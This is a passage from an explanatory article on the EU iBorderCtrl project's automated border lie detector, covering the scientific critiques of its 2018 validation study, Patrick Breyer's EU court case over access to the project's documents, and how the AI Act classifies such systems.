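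Officers of the TSA, which ran SPOT, kept him in the screening area for at least 30 minutes. According to the ACLU, the civil liberties organisation that represented him, a supervisor then asked whether he knew who had carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001 and what language Osama bin Laden spoke. A city police officer handcuffed him and took him to the airport police station. Midpage's summary of the later court ruling, *Nicholas George v. William Rehiel* (2013), states that police held him in a cell for more than four hours, handcuffed for about two of them. Two FBI agents eventually interviewed him for half an hour and concluded that he was not a threat.

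Behaviour screening may not have caused the arrest. In the ACLU's *George v. TSA*, George's lawyers attribute it to the flashcards and the book. But WHYY's *TSA detention of Pa. student in 2009 remains a federal case* recounts that a TSA spokeswoman said in 2009 that the agency had called the police because of his behaviour. There is no public record of a SPOT score for him. The case, which involved no machine, shows what can happen after officers decide that someone is suspicious, whatever first drew their attention.

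George sued three TSA employees and two FBI agents, alleging that they had violated his right to free speech and improperly searched and arrested him. A district judge allowed the case to proceed. The Associated Press (2013) reported that a federal appeals court overturned that ruling in December 2013 and accepted the agents' claim of immunity. The judge who wrote the decision placed the TSA's part in the detention "at the outer boundary of the Fourth Amendment", which protects people against unreasonable searches and seizures, but still considered it reasonable for the agency to detain him briefly.

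The court treated the hours in the cell as the responsibility of the city police, separately from the TSA's initial suspicion. A traveller flagged by a lie detector could face a similar difficulty in holding anyone responsible for the harm. The developer would have supplied a score, the border guard would have ordered a check, and other officers might have carried out the detention, so each could blame the others.

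### Whether anyone has been refused entry

No border authority is publicly known to have refused someone entry because of an AI lie detector. iBorderCtrl's developers said that guards could not use ADDS for real checks, and the one traveller known to have received a suspicious result faced no further examination. AVATAR's results at Nogales did not affect whether applicants joined the fast lane. The Dutch research organisation TNO worked on TRESSPASS, a later EU project with a tool that recorded behaviour during border interviews. TNO's *Technologische ondersteuning van interviews in TRESSPASS* (2026) states that the tool recorded only test subjects who had given explicit consent and that no real traveller received a risk score.

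The Commission has continued to distinguish between research and use. *EU‑funded lie‑detectors for migrants make their debut* (Bonini, 2026) quotes a reply from Magnus Brunner, the commissioner responsible for migration, saying that "funding research does not imply their deployment." The available evidence on the 2018 and 2019 pilots is consistent with his statement. If a border authority used such a system regularly, the absence of known refusals would be much weaker evidence that none had occurred, because travellers would rarely find out that a score had counted against them.

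## The scientific case against the system and the replies to it

Nearly all the scientific criticism of iBorderCtrl draws on one experiment, the 2018 suitcase study, in which 17 volunteers lied to an on-screen officer and 15 told the truth. Critics and defenders of ADDS both have to rely on this study because the border pilots produced no public error rates. Critics object to the data, the sample size, using such a test where few people lie, and the idea that a face reveals deception at all. Some of these objections are much stronger than others.

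### One label for each volunteer

O'Shea and colleagues put each volunteer in either the truthful or the deceptive group for the whole interview, so a network that recognised a person could label every second of that person's video correctly. In the first test, the training data included all 32 people, so the accuracy of about 96 percent is no evidence that ADDS can detect lies.

Machine learning researchers call this fault subject leakage. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026), a paper about gesture-recognition software for drone rescue operations, lists unusually high accuracy and training and test results that move closely together among the fault's typical symptoms. ADDS had both symptoms. When the team enlarged its network from 11 to 20 neurons, accuracy on truthful video rose from 94.1 to 97.3 percent in training and from 94.3 to 96.6 percent in the test.

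The developers can fairly reply that they expected this and also tested the network on people who were not in its training data, where its accuracy fell to about 75 percent. Many researchers make the mistake without noticing. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) cites a review by Kapoor and Narayanan that found various kinds of data leakage in at least 294 papers.

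There is a second problem with the labels, which testing on strangers does not remove. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik point out that the deceptive volunteers gave true answers as well as false ones. A volunteer with a false name and a hidden packet could truthfully say that she had seen posters of prohibited items. If her whole interview was labelled deceptive, the network learned to recognise people playing the deceptive part rather than false statements. ADDS nevertheless classifies each answer separately, and the developers published no test of whether it can tell one person's lies from the same person's truths.

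Other researchers have avoided this problem by having every participant both lie and tell the truth. *SVC 2025* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection from Miami University in which 80 people each made four videos. They told the truth about someone they liked and someone they disliked, then pretended to dislike a person they liked and to like a person they disliked. Recognising a face doesn't help a system detect lies in this collection, because half of each person's videos are lies.

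### What else set the liars apart

The system scored 75 percent on volunteers it had not been trained on. Recognising individuals cannot explain that score, but a trait shared by many of the deceptive volunteers could. All 17 deceptive volunteers had just learned a false identity, and 41 percent of them were women, compared with 20 percent of the truthful group.

A lie detector can look much more accurate than it is if one sex lies more often in the test clips. Ara Mambreyan and Elena Punskaya demonstrated this at the University of Cambridge with 121 courtroom clips that many developers use. Some teams had reported 99 percent accuracy on them. Mambreyan reports in *Investigating Computer Vision-Based Approaches in Lie Detection* that 64.5 percent of the women's clips were lies, compared with 26.7 percent of the men's. Calling every woman a liar and every man honest would have been correct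 for 82 of the 121 clips, or 68 percent.

Mambreyan trained several programs to recognise only a person's sex and then counted "female" as "lie". These programs were right 60 to 65 percent of the time, while the same types of program trained on actual lies and truths scored 72 to 78 percent. Mambreyan and Punskaya report in *Dataset Bias in Deception Detection* that, with a different set of video features, the program trained only to recognise sex was more accurate than the one trained on lies (64.6 percent against 57.4 percent), though it did worse on a second measure. When they tested the leading methods on recordings without the imbalance, the methods did no better than chance.

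The team supplied each person's sex as one of the 38 inputs, so ADDS did not have to infer it. The published results nevertheless contain some evidence that the network used more than sex. In five of the nine test pairs, both people were of the same sex. A network that relied on sex alone would be right about exactly one person in each of these pairs and would average 50 percent. ADDS averaged 72 percent. Five pairs is a very small sample, but the result counts against the theory that ADDS only distinguished women from men.

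The false identities are harder to rule out, because every liar had one and no truth teller did. The network may have detected the effort of recalling a new biography. The team could have separated that effort from lying by giving the truthful volunteers something new to memorise as well, such as a real itinerary.

Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik add a statistical objection. The network received 38 numbers for each second of video but was trained on only 30 people at a time. If one typical list of 38 numbers represents each person, some weighted sum of those numbers will almost always separate 30 people perfectly into any two groups, even groups chosen by coin toss. The network's developers had more than 86,000 of these lists, but they came from the same few people.

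Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik conclude that the network very likely overfitted, meaning that it memorised quirks of its training data, and that this is why it beat chance. Overfitting is plausible, since the network's accuracy varied so much from one stranger to the next, but it does not explain why the network beat chance. Memorising the quirks of 30 people does not help a network judge two strangers, and usually makes its judgements worse. The extra accuracy must come from something that the deceptive strangers shared with the deceptive volunteers in the training data, which could be lying or the false identities.

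#### Would better data help?

The developers thought that more realistic lies would improve the results. According to Computing's *EU is testing AI-controlled border crossing*, they believed that accuracy had stayed around 75 percent because they had asked their volunteers to lie. Real liars have more to lose and might give themselves away more clearly. Dinges and colleagues found some support for this, since their programs did better on courtroom recordings than on recordings of people with little at stake. But they used the courtroom collection that Mambreyan and Punskaya criticised, so its imbalance may explain part of the advantage. Honest travellers also have more to lose at a border than in a laboratory, which could produce more false positives.

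The developers wanted a larger and more varied group of volunteers, which would probably help too if the people the system later judged were in the same situation as the volunteers. Detectors have generally done badly when the situation changes. When Dinges and colleagues tested programs across collections of recordings, most results were poor, and some were worse than guessing.

Newer software has reduced this problem without solving it. In 2025, Lin and colleagues ran a competition for programs that detect lies across different collections, and the best of 21 teams reached 62.4 percent. *SVC 2026* (Zhu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner of the next round reached 71.4 percent with a system that translated facial movements into written descriptions and had a language model analyse them. The runner-up reached 57.6 percent. Another program, *DecepGPT* (2026), scored 87.8 percent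 on the courtroom clips but averaged 60 percent when its developers trained it on two other collections and tested it on a third. The collections consist of laboratory recordings, game shows and trials, so none of these figures shows how well a program would work at a border crossing.

### What nine pairs can show

Even if the suitcase data had no other faults, nine liars and nine truth tellers could give only a rough estimate of accuracy. A confidence interval shows how rough. For a small sample, the usual formula is:

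95 percent interval = average ± t × (standard deviation ÷ √n)

The standard deviation measures how widely results spread around their average, n is the number of people, and t is a multiplier that depends on n and is about 2.31 for nine people. The nine deceptive volunteers had an average accuracy of 73.7 percent and a standard deviation of 34.3 points. The margin is therefore 2.31 × 34.3 ÷ √9, or about 26 points, and the interval runs from 47 to 100 percent. ADDS may catch nearly all liars of this kind, or it may do slightly worse than chance.

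For the truthful volunteers the interval runs from 57 to 94 percent. If ADDS classifies every answer as either truthful or deceptive, its false positive rate could be anywhere from 6 to 43 percent. At the upper end, a border agency would stop about seven times as many honest people as at the lower end.

The developers can make a better case by combining the two groups. A network that leans towards "deceptive" does well on liars and badly on truth tellers, so averaging the two people in each pair cancels the bias. The nine pair averages range from 43 to 100 percent, and their mean is 74.6 percent, with an interval of 61 to 89 percent. That interval excludes 50 percent, so the developers' table supports their narrow claim to have beaten chance.

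That interval somewhat understates the uncertainty because the results are not fully independent. The nine networks shared most of their training data, and the random draw may have picked the same volunteer more than once. The team also set the cut-offs for "truthful" and "deceptive" by hand using data from the suitcase experiment, which may have inflated the scores. A result above chance shows only that the network found some difference between the two groups, and the false identities may explain that difference.

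The team could have made a precise estimate without an enormous study. If other liars varied as much as these nine, about 180 of them would have brought the margin of error down to 5 points. The 100 volunteers the team later recorded would have brought it down to about 10 points if half of them had lied.

### From accuracy to flags

The calculation that critics cite most often accepts the developers' figures and asks what would happen at a border. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik assume that ADDS flags 73.66 percent of liars and 24.45 percent of honest travellers, and that 5 percent of travellers lie. Of 1,000 people:

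| | Lying | Truthful | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 37 | 232 | 269 |
| Passed | 13 | 718 | 731 |
| All | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 269 travellers flagged, 37 are lying. The positive predictive value is therefore about 14 percent, and roughly six out of seven flagged travellers are honest. A pass is more reliable, since 98 percent of the travellers ADDS clears are telling the truth, but that is only slightly higher than the 95 percent among all travellers.

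The result depends heavily on how many travellers lie. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik calculated it for several base rates, and the last column below uses the same formula with the 85 percent accuracy the developers hoped to reach.

| Travellers who lie | Correct flags at the 2018 accuracy | Correct flags at 85% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 50% | 65% |
| 1 in 20 | 14% | 23% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% |
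| 1 in 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.06% |

Raising the network's accuracy to 85 percent would therefore have done little to increase the share of its flags that were right. If one traveller in 1,000 is lying and ADDS still catches 74 percent of liars, its false positive rate would have to fall from 24 percent to about 0.07 percent for half of its flags to be right.

No one knows the base rate of lying, and Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik found no estimate in the project's public documents. The rate also depends on what counts as a lie. Perhaps one traveller in 20 says something untrue about money or a relationship, while very few are smuggling weapons. A high base rate makes the flags more accurate but less useful, because most of the liars are then people a border agency has little reason to stop. Voluntary registration would probably lower the rate, since smugglers could choose the ordinary queue to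 avoid the test.

#### People and answers

The calculation treats 24.45 percent as the probability that ADDS flags an honest person, but the figure is an average of accuracy scores, apparently over answers. The paper does not discuss this weakness. An interview contains many answers, and the public documents do not say how many must be judged deceptive for a traveller to be rated "medium risk" or "high risk".

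The result depends heavily on the share of answers that ADDS must classify as deceptive before it flags someone. Suppose the share must be more than half. In the 2018 test, ADDS would then have flagged seven of the nine liars and one of the nine truth tellers, assuming it classified every answer as either deceptive or truthful. If 5 percent of the people tested were liars, about 27 percent of flags would be correct. If exactly half were enough, ADDS would have flagged three truth tellers, and the figure would drop to 11 percent. The figure of 14 percent is thus a reasonable estimate within a range that is wide but low throughout.

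If the false positive rate does hold for each answer, an honest traveller who answers 16 questions should expect about four false flags (16 × 0.2445 = 3.9). The Intercept's reporter received four, which critics presented as an embarrassing failure. Her result matches what the developers' own figures predict for an average honest person, although one interview cannot confirm the rate.

Four false flags per interview is also an average. At their 2018 rates, three of the nine truthful volunteers would have received no false flags in an interview of 16 questions, and the woman whose answers were classified correctly 38 percent of the time would have received about ten. If the same people are misread each time they travel, they will bear most of the harm from the system's mistakes.

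### Whether a flag justifies a second look

Defenders can reply that a low positive predictive value is no objection to a first filter, which only has to find a group worth examining more closely. ADDS was only supposed to prompt a closer check by a guard, and many useful medical screening tests also produce more false alarms than true positives.

By that standard, ADDS would be useful if its figures held up. A flag multiplies the odds that a traveller is lying by 73.66 ÷ 24.45, or about three. If 5 percent of travellers lie, a flag raises those odds from 1:19 to about 3:19. Out of 1,000 travellers, ADDS would flag 269, including 37 liars, while a random selection of 269 would include about 13. That would help an agency that can carry out only a limited number of thorough checks.

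The benefit shrinks quickly as lying becomes rarer. If one traveller in 1,000 is lying, a flag raises the probability to three in 1,000, and a sensible guard would treat the flagged traveller much like anyone else. The factor of three is also uncertain. The extremes of the two confidence intervals allow values from 1.1, which would be almost worthless, to about 17, which would be very useful.

The checks also take time, although iBorderCtrl was supposed to shorten queues. ADDS would send more than a quarter of travellers for a second check. If each took 13 minutes, the average for referral screening under the US SPOT programme, guards would spend 58 hours on them for every 1,000 travellers. An agency could raise the threshold to flag fewer people, but it would then miss more liars. The project also planned to give low-risk travellers a shorter check, so the 13 liars whom ADDS cleared might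 face less scrutiny than they would have without it.

Minkin and Brandner argue for a stricter standard, under which such a system is justified only if it is more accurate than human experts. They cite a study in which trained parole officers detected lies with 76.7 percent accuracy, slightly better than ADDS. One good result for parole officers is weak evidence, since Bond and DePaulo found that professionals in general perform close to chance. The standard is also too strict for a filter, because a mediocre test can still help a better one if the two make different mistakes.

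It is doubtful that ADDS and a border guard make different mistakes. If both react to nervousness, the guard will tend to repeat the system's errors. The guard would also not start afresh, since in a description of the procedure that AlgorithmWatch quotes, a guard takes over only after the software has recalculated the traveller's risk. A search or document check would be more independent of the first result but, as with the polygraph, it cannot test what a visitor says about future plans.

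Screening can catch liars only if officers act on the results. In the one documented case, officers never carried out the further checks that the reporter's score should have triggered, so the case tells us little about how the second look would work.

### Faces, emotions and a detector without a theory

The remaining objection is that faces do not reveal what the system is meant to detect. Critics usually base it on *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and four other scientists. They examined the common belief that a scowl reveals anger and a smile reveals happiness. They found that people make the expected faces more often than chance would predict, but that the way people express an emotion varies considerably across cultures, situations, and even individuals in the same situation. Similar facial movements can express different emotions, and a scowl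 often expresses no emotion.

The review warns that attempts to read people's inner states from facial movements alone are "at best incomplete and at worst entirely lack validity", however sophisticated the software. Techdirt's *Europe's Latest Border Security Efforts Combines Junk Science With Lie Detectors* quotes the passage and concludes that it is no surprise Silent Talker cannot detect lies.

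Research on micro-expressions is just as discouraging for automated lie detection. Dinges and colleagues tried to build software that recognises them. The available collections of recordings were too small, so they merged two and kept only the three most common types of expression. Their program was about 80 percent accurate on recordings from the collections it had trained on, but no better than guessing on recordings from another collection. They recommend against using micro-expressions to detect deception until better recordings exist. They also cite a study by Jordan and colleagues, which suggested that micro-expressions may not make lie detection more accurate.

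Minkin and Brandner add that even a correctly recognised micro-expression may reveal only a suppressed emotion. They mention a survey by Paul Ekman in which only 16 percent of emotion researchers favoured the classification of emotions that his theory implies.

Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik make the more practical objection that the shortest micro-expressions last a twenty-fifth of a second, or about one frame of ADDS's video. The original Silent Talker recorded only half as many frames per second.

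#### Whether the objection reaches ADDS

The developers can reply that microgestures differ from micro-expressions, since ADDS assigns no emotion to the movements it combines. Minkin and Brandner accept the logic of this reply, although they think the system is unjustified. They think a disputed theory may not matter if the system separates true statements from false ones accurately enough, and that even a universally accepted theory would not justify using an inaccurate one. The findings of Barrett and her colleagues, who did not test Silent Talker, therefore do not refute it, and Techdirt's inference is too hasty.

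Their findings do make its success less likely. ADDS applies one pattern to every face, so it can work only if liars of different cultures and in different situations move in similar ways. If people do not show even anger consistently, they are unlikely to show deception consistently, since a liar may be afraid, bored or amused. Kristina Suchotzki and Matthias Gamer made a related point about ADDS in a 2024 paper that AlgorithmWatch quotes at length. They wrote that decades of research have found no cue or combination of cues unique to deception, and no theory that convincingly predicts one.

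The reply does not refute the objection about frame rates either. O'Shea and colleagues describe microgestures as much more fine-grained than micro-expressions. In a quick blink, an eye goes from open to half open within a frame or two, so a webcam will often miss the change.

Doing without a theory also makes it harder for engineers to predict where a pattern will hold. If lying always raised the temperature of the nose by a known mechanism, a test on 32 people in Manchester would be a reasonable guide to what happens at the Serbian border. Without such a mechanism, the only way to find out whether the pattern holds there is to test it there. O'Shea and colleagues seem to have recognised the value of an explanation in other methods, since they listed an explanatory model among the perceived advantages of brain scanning over the polygraph. If ADDS needs no theory, the emotion research does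 not undermine it, but the lack of published field results becomes much more serious.

The project's publicity went beyond this modest position. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik note that its website promised to move "beyond biometrics and onto biomarkers of deceit". In medicine, a biomarker is an objective sign of a patient's condition that doctors can measure accurately and reproducibly. Calling facial movements a biomarker of deceit implies that lying has a stable bodily sign, the claim that the developers said they did not need to make.

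### "Pseudoscience" or "unvalidated"

Critics called iBorderCtrl pseudoscience from the start. The Guardian used the word in a November 2018 headline about criticism of the system. Minkin and Brandner trace the charge against deception detection in general to a report that year by the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York. Riccardo Coluccini of the Hermes Center, an Italian digital rights organisation, asked in The Intercept how the consortium could justify "such a pseudoscientific technology".

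Philosophers have never agreed on a definition of pseudoscience, but the word usually describes work that claims the authority of science while its supporters avoid tests that could prove them wrong, or ignore the results. Calling work pseudoscience is therefore a more serious charge than calling it bad or unfinished science. O'Shea and colleagues are similarly harsh about a rival method, voice stress analysis. They write that it does no better than chance whatever theory its supporters adopt, and repeat another paper's description of it as "charlatanry".

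Their own 2018 paper does not fit the definition well. It states a hypothesis that could have been proved wrong, explains why its favourable first result is weak evidence, and reports a score of 10 percent for one of the liars as well as the perfect scores. It also says that the team had too little data. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik were able to use its tables to criticise the system.

The way the developers promoted the technology is harder to defend. The same paper concludes from earlier research that avatars "will be suitable for detecting deception in border crossing interviews", though nobody had shown this. Members of the team held a patent on Silent Talker and were selling the system through their own company. Patrick Breyer, the member of the European Parliament who criticised the project, pointed out that the only scientific assessments of the technology came from the team's own university.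 According to Suchotzki and Gamer, nobody seems to have tested the technology on larger, independent samples before the EU paid for trials at its borders.

Andrew McStay resisted the word because he objected to the use of emotional AI at borders, not to the whole field. He also told Warin that he worried about the people who label facial expressions by hand for such software, because their assumptions can end up in it. His distinction is useful, since software that recognises a smile or a drowsy driver may work well even if lie detection does not. But it is a defence of emotion recognition, which ADDS does not do by its developers' account, so ADDS has to be judged on its own record.

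"Unvalidated" describes that record more accurately, because nobody has shown how often the system is right about people like those it would judge. The word fits the 2018 results without accusing anyone of bad faith, and it might no longer apply after a good field study. But it can suggest that the system is finished and only needs certification. Years of research on cues to deception, and the poor performance of similar programs outside the settings they were trained in, give good reason to expect that ADDS would fail a good field study. "Pseudoscientific" fairly describes the claim that the project had found biomarkers of deceit, but not the experiment itself.

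## The court case over the project's documents, 2018 to 2023

The iBorderCtrl partners had to send regular reports on ethics, law and technical progress to the European Research Executive Agency (REA), which managed their EU grant. These reports were the obvious place to look for the lie detector's error rates and any assessment of whether border guards could lawfully use it. Travellers could ask for their own scores under data protection law, but anyone who wanted the reports had to request them under a separate EU law on public access to documents.

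Researchers at the Hermes Center, an Italian digital rights organisation, made such a request. The Intercept reported that they received hundreds of pages, many of them completely blacked out. Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party politician who entered the European Parliament in 2019, took the agency to court.

Breyer filed his request on 5 November 2018, a few days after the border pilots made international news. He asked for the papers on the project's authorisation and for the reports the partners had written since. According to the EU General Court's *Sentenza del Tribunale (Decima Sezione)* (2021), the first judgment in the case, the agency's final answer in January 2019 covered 15 reports. One was already public, and the agency released three with passages blacked out and refused to release the other 11. It did not mention the authorisation papers. Breyer sued in March 2019.

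### The access rule and its exception

Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens and residents a right to see documents that EU bodies hold, including those received from outsiders. Applicants do not have to give a reason. An EU body may refuse if disclosure would harm one of several listed interests, such as the commercial interests of a person or company.

To rely on this exception, an agency has to work through three questions:

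1. Does the document contain commercially sensitive information?
2. Would releasing it cause specific and actual harm to the company or university concerned?
3. If so, does the exception cover the whole document or only parts of it?

If only some passages are sensitive, the agency must release the rest. It must also release the sensitive passages if there is an "overriding public interest in disclosure". Once the agency has shown that disclosure would cause harm, the applicant has to show that the public interest outweighs it.

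A second regulation, on the EU's research programme, promised confidentiality to grant recipients. The iBorderCtrl grant agreement extended this promise until the end of August 2023, four years after the 36-month project ended. REA argued that it could presume that any report marked "confidential" was commercially sensitive. The General Court accepted the marking as a sign that the content might be sensitive, but ruled that the agency still had to examine each report.

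### Why the agency wanted secrecy

REA mainly argued that the reports contained the partners' know-how. It said competitors could learn the partners' strategies and weak points before bidding against them for a contract, or copy their methods into rival products and patent applications. It also said investors might lose interest once the information was public. The agency feared for the reputation of the partners and the people associated with them.

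The progress reports illustrate the know-how argument best. They described completed tasks, technical results and the resources each partner had used. A rival could have used this information to skip steps that had turned out to be unnecessary and to estimate the cost of building something similar. The agency added that researchers might stop applying for EU grants if they could not trust it to keep such material private.

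Patrick Breyer's press briefing on the case, *Transparency lawsuit against secret EU surveillance research*, quotes the agency's lawyer as saying at the February 2021 hearing that "democratic control of research funding is not necessary", on the ground that nobody was yet deciding whether to use the technology. It also reports the agency's position that a project can receive EU money even if science does not recognise its methods. Breyer was the opposing party, and both statements are his account of what the agency's side said in court.

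### What the General Court opened and what stayed closed

The General Court, the lower of the two EU courts involved, ordered the agency to give the judges the complete reports, which Breyer did not get to see. In its judgment in case T-158/19 on 15 December 2021, the court annulled part of the agency's decision.

| Documents | REA in January 2019 | General Court in December 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on the project's authorisation | No answer | REA must answer the request |
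| Ethics adviser's first report; report on profiling and stigmatisation; legal and ethical review | Refused | General discussion of law, policy and ethics not protected; assessment of the project's own tools protected |
| Ethics adviser's CV and letter of acceptance | Refused | Refusal annulled |
| Analysis of requirements | Refused | Border procedures and existing technology not protected; system design protected |
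| System architecture | Refused | Protected, except for general material of the kind found in the reports above |
| Data collection devices | Partly released | Descriptions of products on the market not protected; the partners' recommendations protected |
| Two communication plans | Partly released | Promotion to the public and officials mostly not protected; approaches to business partners protected |
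| Quality plan, two progress reports, two annual reports | Refused | Protected in full |

The court left REA to identify the passages that had to be released, and REA had to make new decisions in line with the judgment.

The judges ruled that the agency could no longer withhold general material in the ethics and legal reports, such as a summary of data protection law or a discussion of "automatic deception detection", but could withhold the partners' analysis of how those rules applied to their own system. The report on profiling included an analysis of false positives and false negatives and a first list of risks with measures against them. The judges considered this material specific to the project and therefore protected, so the part most useful to a critic of ADDS remained confidential.

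REA's reasons fared poorly where the judges could check them against the documents. REA had refused to release the file on the ethics adviser, saying it contained ethical and legal assessments of the technology, but the judges found that it contained a CV and a letter accepting the job. They also rejected the idea that ethical concerns were secret because they might embarrass the partners, since anyone who knew what iBorderCtrl was for could work out that it raised such concerns.

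Even if Breyer had won completely, the documents would not have shown how ADDS performed at the border. The four progress and annual reports covered only the project's first 24 months, which ended in August 2018, before the pilots began. They may have contained earlier technical results. Breyer says that the commissioner for home affairs, replying to his parliamentary questions, admitted that the project never checked its error rate, the share of people it classified as liars, or whether errors were more common in some groups.

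The authorisation papers may reveal more about the science. In 2019 the European Commission said that independent experts had assessed the proposal and that a technical review had confirmed its scientific assumptions, including "the statistical significance of the automatic deception detection system". The developers' 2018 paper reported no significance test, so outsiders had good grounds for wanting to see the experts' reasoning. According to Breyer, the EU refused to release it. The General Court's ruling required REA to respond to the request for the authorisation papers, but did not require it to grant the request.

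In Breyer's lawsuit, REA gave another account of who took part in the pilots, telling the court that only border guards and project staff could participate. Breyer submitted web pages to show that anyone could. The judges accepted the pages as evidence but did not decide who could participate.

### The communication plan that Breyer uncovered

In March 2021, while the case was pending, Breyer sent the court a copy of one of the communication plans after removing the black bars himself. He had also published the copy on his website.

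According to Breyer, the partners acknowledged in the uncovered text that "a statutory legal basis will be required" for using deception detection at borders. "To foster such legal reforms", they planned to present the project to members of parliament, the Commission and border authorities. They also wanted to work with industry so that the system could become the basis for other applications. Breyer called this a misuse of research money for lobbying.

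The project also admitted on its website that there was no legal basis, but the plan to encourage legislators to create one was more significant. EU projects are expected to publicise their results, but a company that stands to sell a product has an interest in how it presents those results to the legislators who could legalise the product. The plan also fits poorly with the Commission's statement that iBorderCtrl did not envisage deploying a working system.

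The General Court criticised Breyer for bypassing the procedure instead of waiting for its ruling. It considered his copy irrelevant to the case and ordered him to pay the costs of the extra exchange of letters. But it held that plans to promote the project to people other than potential business partners were generally not commercial secrets. The passage about legal reform seems to describe such a plan, so REA probably had no valid ground for blacking it out.

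### The appeal to the Court of Justice

Breyer appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, in case C-135/22 P. In his announcement of the appeal, he objected that the public still could not see the assessments of this particular system's legality, false positives and risk of discrimination. He no longer disputed that the withheld passages were commercially sensitive, but argued that the public interest outweighed the harm. *Breyer Case*, a summary by the law firm DeBandt of the judgment of 7 September 2023, sets out four arguments.

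Breyer argued that taxpayers had paid for the whole project and should be able to see what they had bought. The Court of Justice accepted that EU funding for a new technology can create a public interest in access. But the same is true of many research projects, and the court considered such a general reason insufficient to override the partners' interests.

The lower court had not denied the interest of scientists, the media and the public, but had held that the normal publication of results would satisfy it, since grant recipients have to disseminate their findings and make peer-reviewed articles freely available. It had added that EU institutions and member states could request further information. The Court of Justice found this last point wrong because officials have to keep such information confidential, so their access does not help a journalist or psychologist who wants to check it.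 The rest of the lower court's reasoning stood, and the argument failed.

Breyer also claimed a specific public interest in examining the technology's scientific basis and whether it worked. DeBandt does not report a separate answer to this argument, which failed with the rest of the appeal. It was arguably his best argument, because general publications about a project are a poor substitute for its error analysis, particularly when the developers choose what to publish.

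The General Court had noted that the grant rules required the partners to respect fundamental rights and the Commission to supervise them, and that an independent adviser had reviewed the project's ethics. The Court of Justice held that this reasoning was an error of law, because a duty to respect rights does not create a presumption that the partners have respected them. The duty therefore cannot justify withholding the documents people would need to check whether the partners complied.

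#### Why the errors did not change the result

An appeal over an error in a lower court's reasoning succeeds only if the result depends on that error. According to DeBandt, the Court of Justice treated both faulty passages as additional reasons that the General Court had given for completeness.

On fundamental rights, the General Court had also reasoned that iBorderCtrl was a research project whose only purpose was to test technology. Breyer had not claimed that the partners violated the rights of anyone in the pilots. He was concerned that authorities might later use the system on travellers, and the court thought the public could debate this using the published results. This reasoning was enough to support the refusal without the mistaken passage, so the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal.

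The ruling still helps later applicants, because an agency can no longer answer concerns about rights merely by pointing to the rules that protect them. DeBandt calls it a first step towards recognising an overriding public interest, which EU courts have been reluctant to do. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission on the application in 2023 of Regulation (EC)* (2024) lists the case among those that clarified the concept. It also reports that commercial interests accounted for 9.1 percent of the exceptions the Commission applied to first requests in 2023, second only to privacy, so the issue could arise often.

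### What the released documents showed

After the first judgment, the agency released many of the documents in full or in part, and Patrick Breyer published them on the day of the second judgment. In *Breyer’s lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research*, he says the documents prove that everyone involved knew using the lie detector would be illegal and unethical.

That conclusion is stronger than the known contents support. The partners knew that using ADDS at borders would need a new law, but that does not mean that no law could permit it. The judgment also allowed REA to withhold the passages in which the partners assessed the legality and ethics of their own system, and Breyer himself complains of "far-reaching" redactions on these subjects. The general discussion that remained shows that the partners had identified questions of data protection and fundamental rights,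 but not what they concluded about ADDS.

Breyer also drew lessons for other projects. In his reading, the public can request documents while research is still under way, the results are not automatically secret, and EU bodies may treat only the "tools and technologies" developed in a project as trade secrets. The first two points are consistent with the General Court's approach. The third is too optimistic, because the court also protected iBorderCtrl's quality management plan, including the division of responsibilities and the procedures for checking results.

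### Know-how and error rates

The argument for secrecy is convincing for source code, system design and negotiations with business partners. Companies might well avoid a research programme if joining it meant revealing all of this to competitors. Universities can have commercial interests too, as the General Court noted and as the Manchester team's sales of Silent Talker show. Breyer replied that patents already protected the technology, but a patent does not cover everything a developer learns while building a system.

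The argument is much weaker for tests of accuracy. A competitor who learned that ADDS wrongly flags a quarter of honest people would not know how to build it. Publishing such a figure could hurt sales, but it would do so by informing customers about the product. Breyer argued similarly in court that independent scientists need to test a technology before a public authority buys it. This case was difficult because the partners had discussed errors together with the design of their tools. Future grant agreements could avoid the problem by requiring a separate public report on error rates, without the technical details.

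REA defended secrecy partly by arguing that the results had commercial value, and played down the public interest by arguing that the project was only research. A prototype can be both commercially valuable and only research, but if the public has to wait for the documents until an authority wants to use the system, the EU will already have spent the money and the developers will have had years to promote it. In the opening speech at the hearing, Breyer's lawyer stressed that the EU was paying the full cost of developing a high-risk technology that raised basic ethical questions (Breyer, 2021, *Einführungsvortrag Rechtsanwalt Jonas Breyer (Klägerseite) in der mündlichen Verhandlung*).

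Both courts relied on the partners to publish their results, which looks like the weakest part of the judgments in hindsight. The partners published the 2018 experiment but no error rates from the border pilots. The confidentiality period in the grant agreement ended a week before the Court of Justice ruled, but AlgorithmWatch could not obtain the pilot documents even a year later.

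## How the EU AI Act treats lie detectors at borders, 2021 to 2026

The European Commission proposed the Artificial Intelligence Act on 21 April 2021, while Patrick Breyer's lawsuit over the iBorderCtrl documents was still before the General Court. The EU adopted the Act in June 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. It classifies lie detectors at borders as high-risk rather than banning them, so an authority may use one only if the system meets a list of requirements and some other law permits its use. The requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a late amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027.

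### From the 2021 proposal to the 2024 text

The Commission's proposal put polygraphs and similar tools used by border authorities on the high-risk list, along with systems that detect a person's emotional state. In most other settings, anyone using emotion recognition would mainly have had to tell people about it.

The EU's data protection bodies objected within two months. In a joint opinion of June 2021, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor called using AI to infer emotions "highly undesirable" and asked for a ban with narrow exceptions, such as for health. The Board brings together the national data protection authorities, and Giovanni Buttarelli headed the Supervisor's office when he criticised iBorderCtrl. In November 2021 more than a hundred civil society organisations, including EDRi, also asked for a ban on emotion recognition.

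Marda and Jakubowska, of the rights groups ARTICLE 19 and EDRi, used iBorderCtrl as an example when they wrote that emotion recognition had "discriminatory and pseudo-scientific foundations" and was incompatible with human rights. They called the project a waste of public money and cited a warning from the UK's Information Commissioner that emotional analysis tools may never work.

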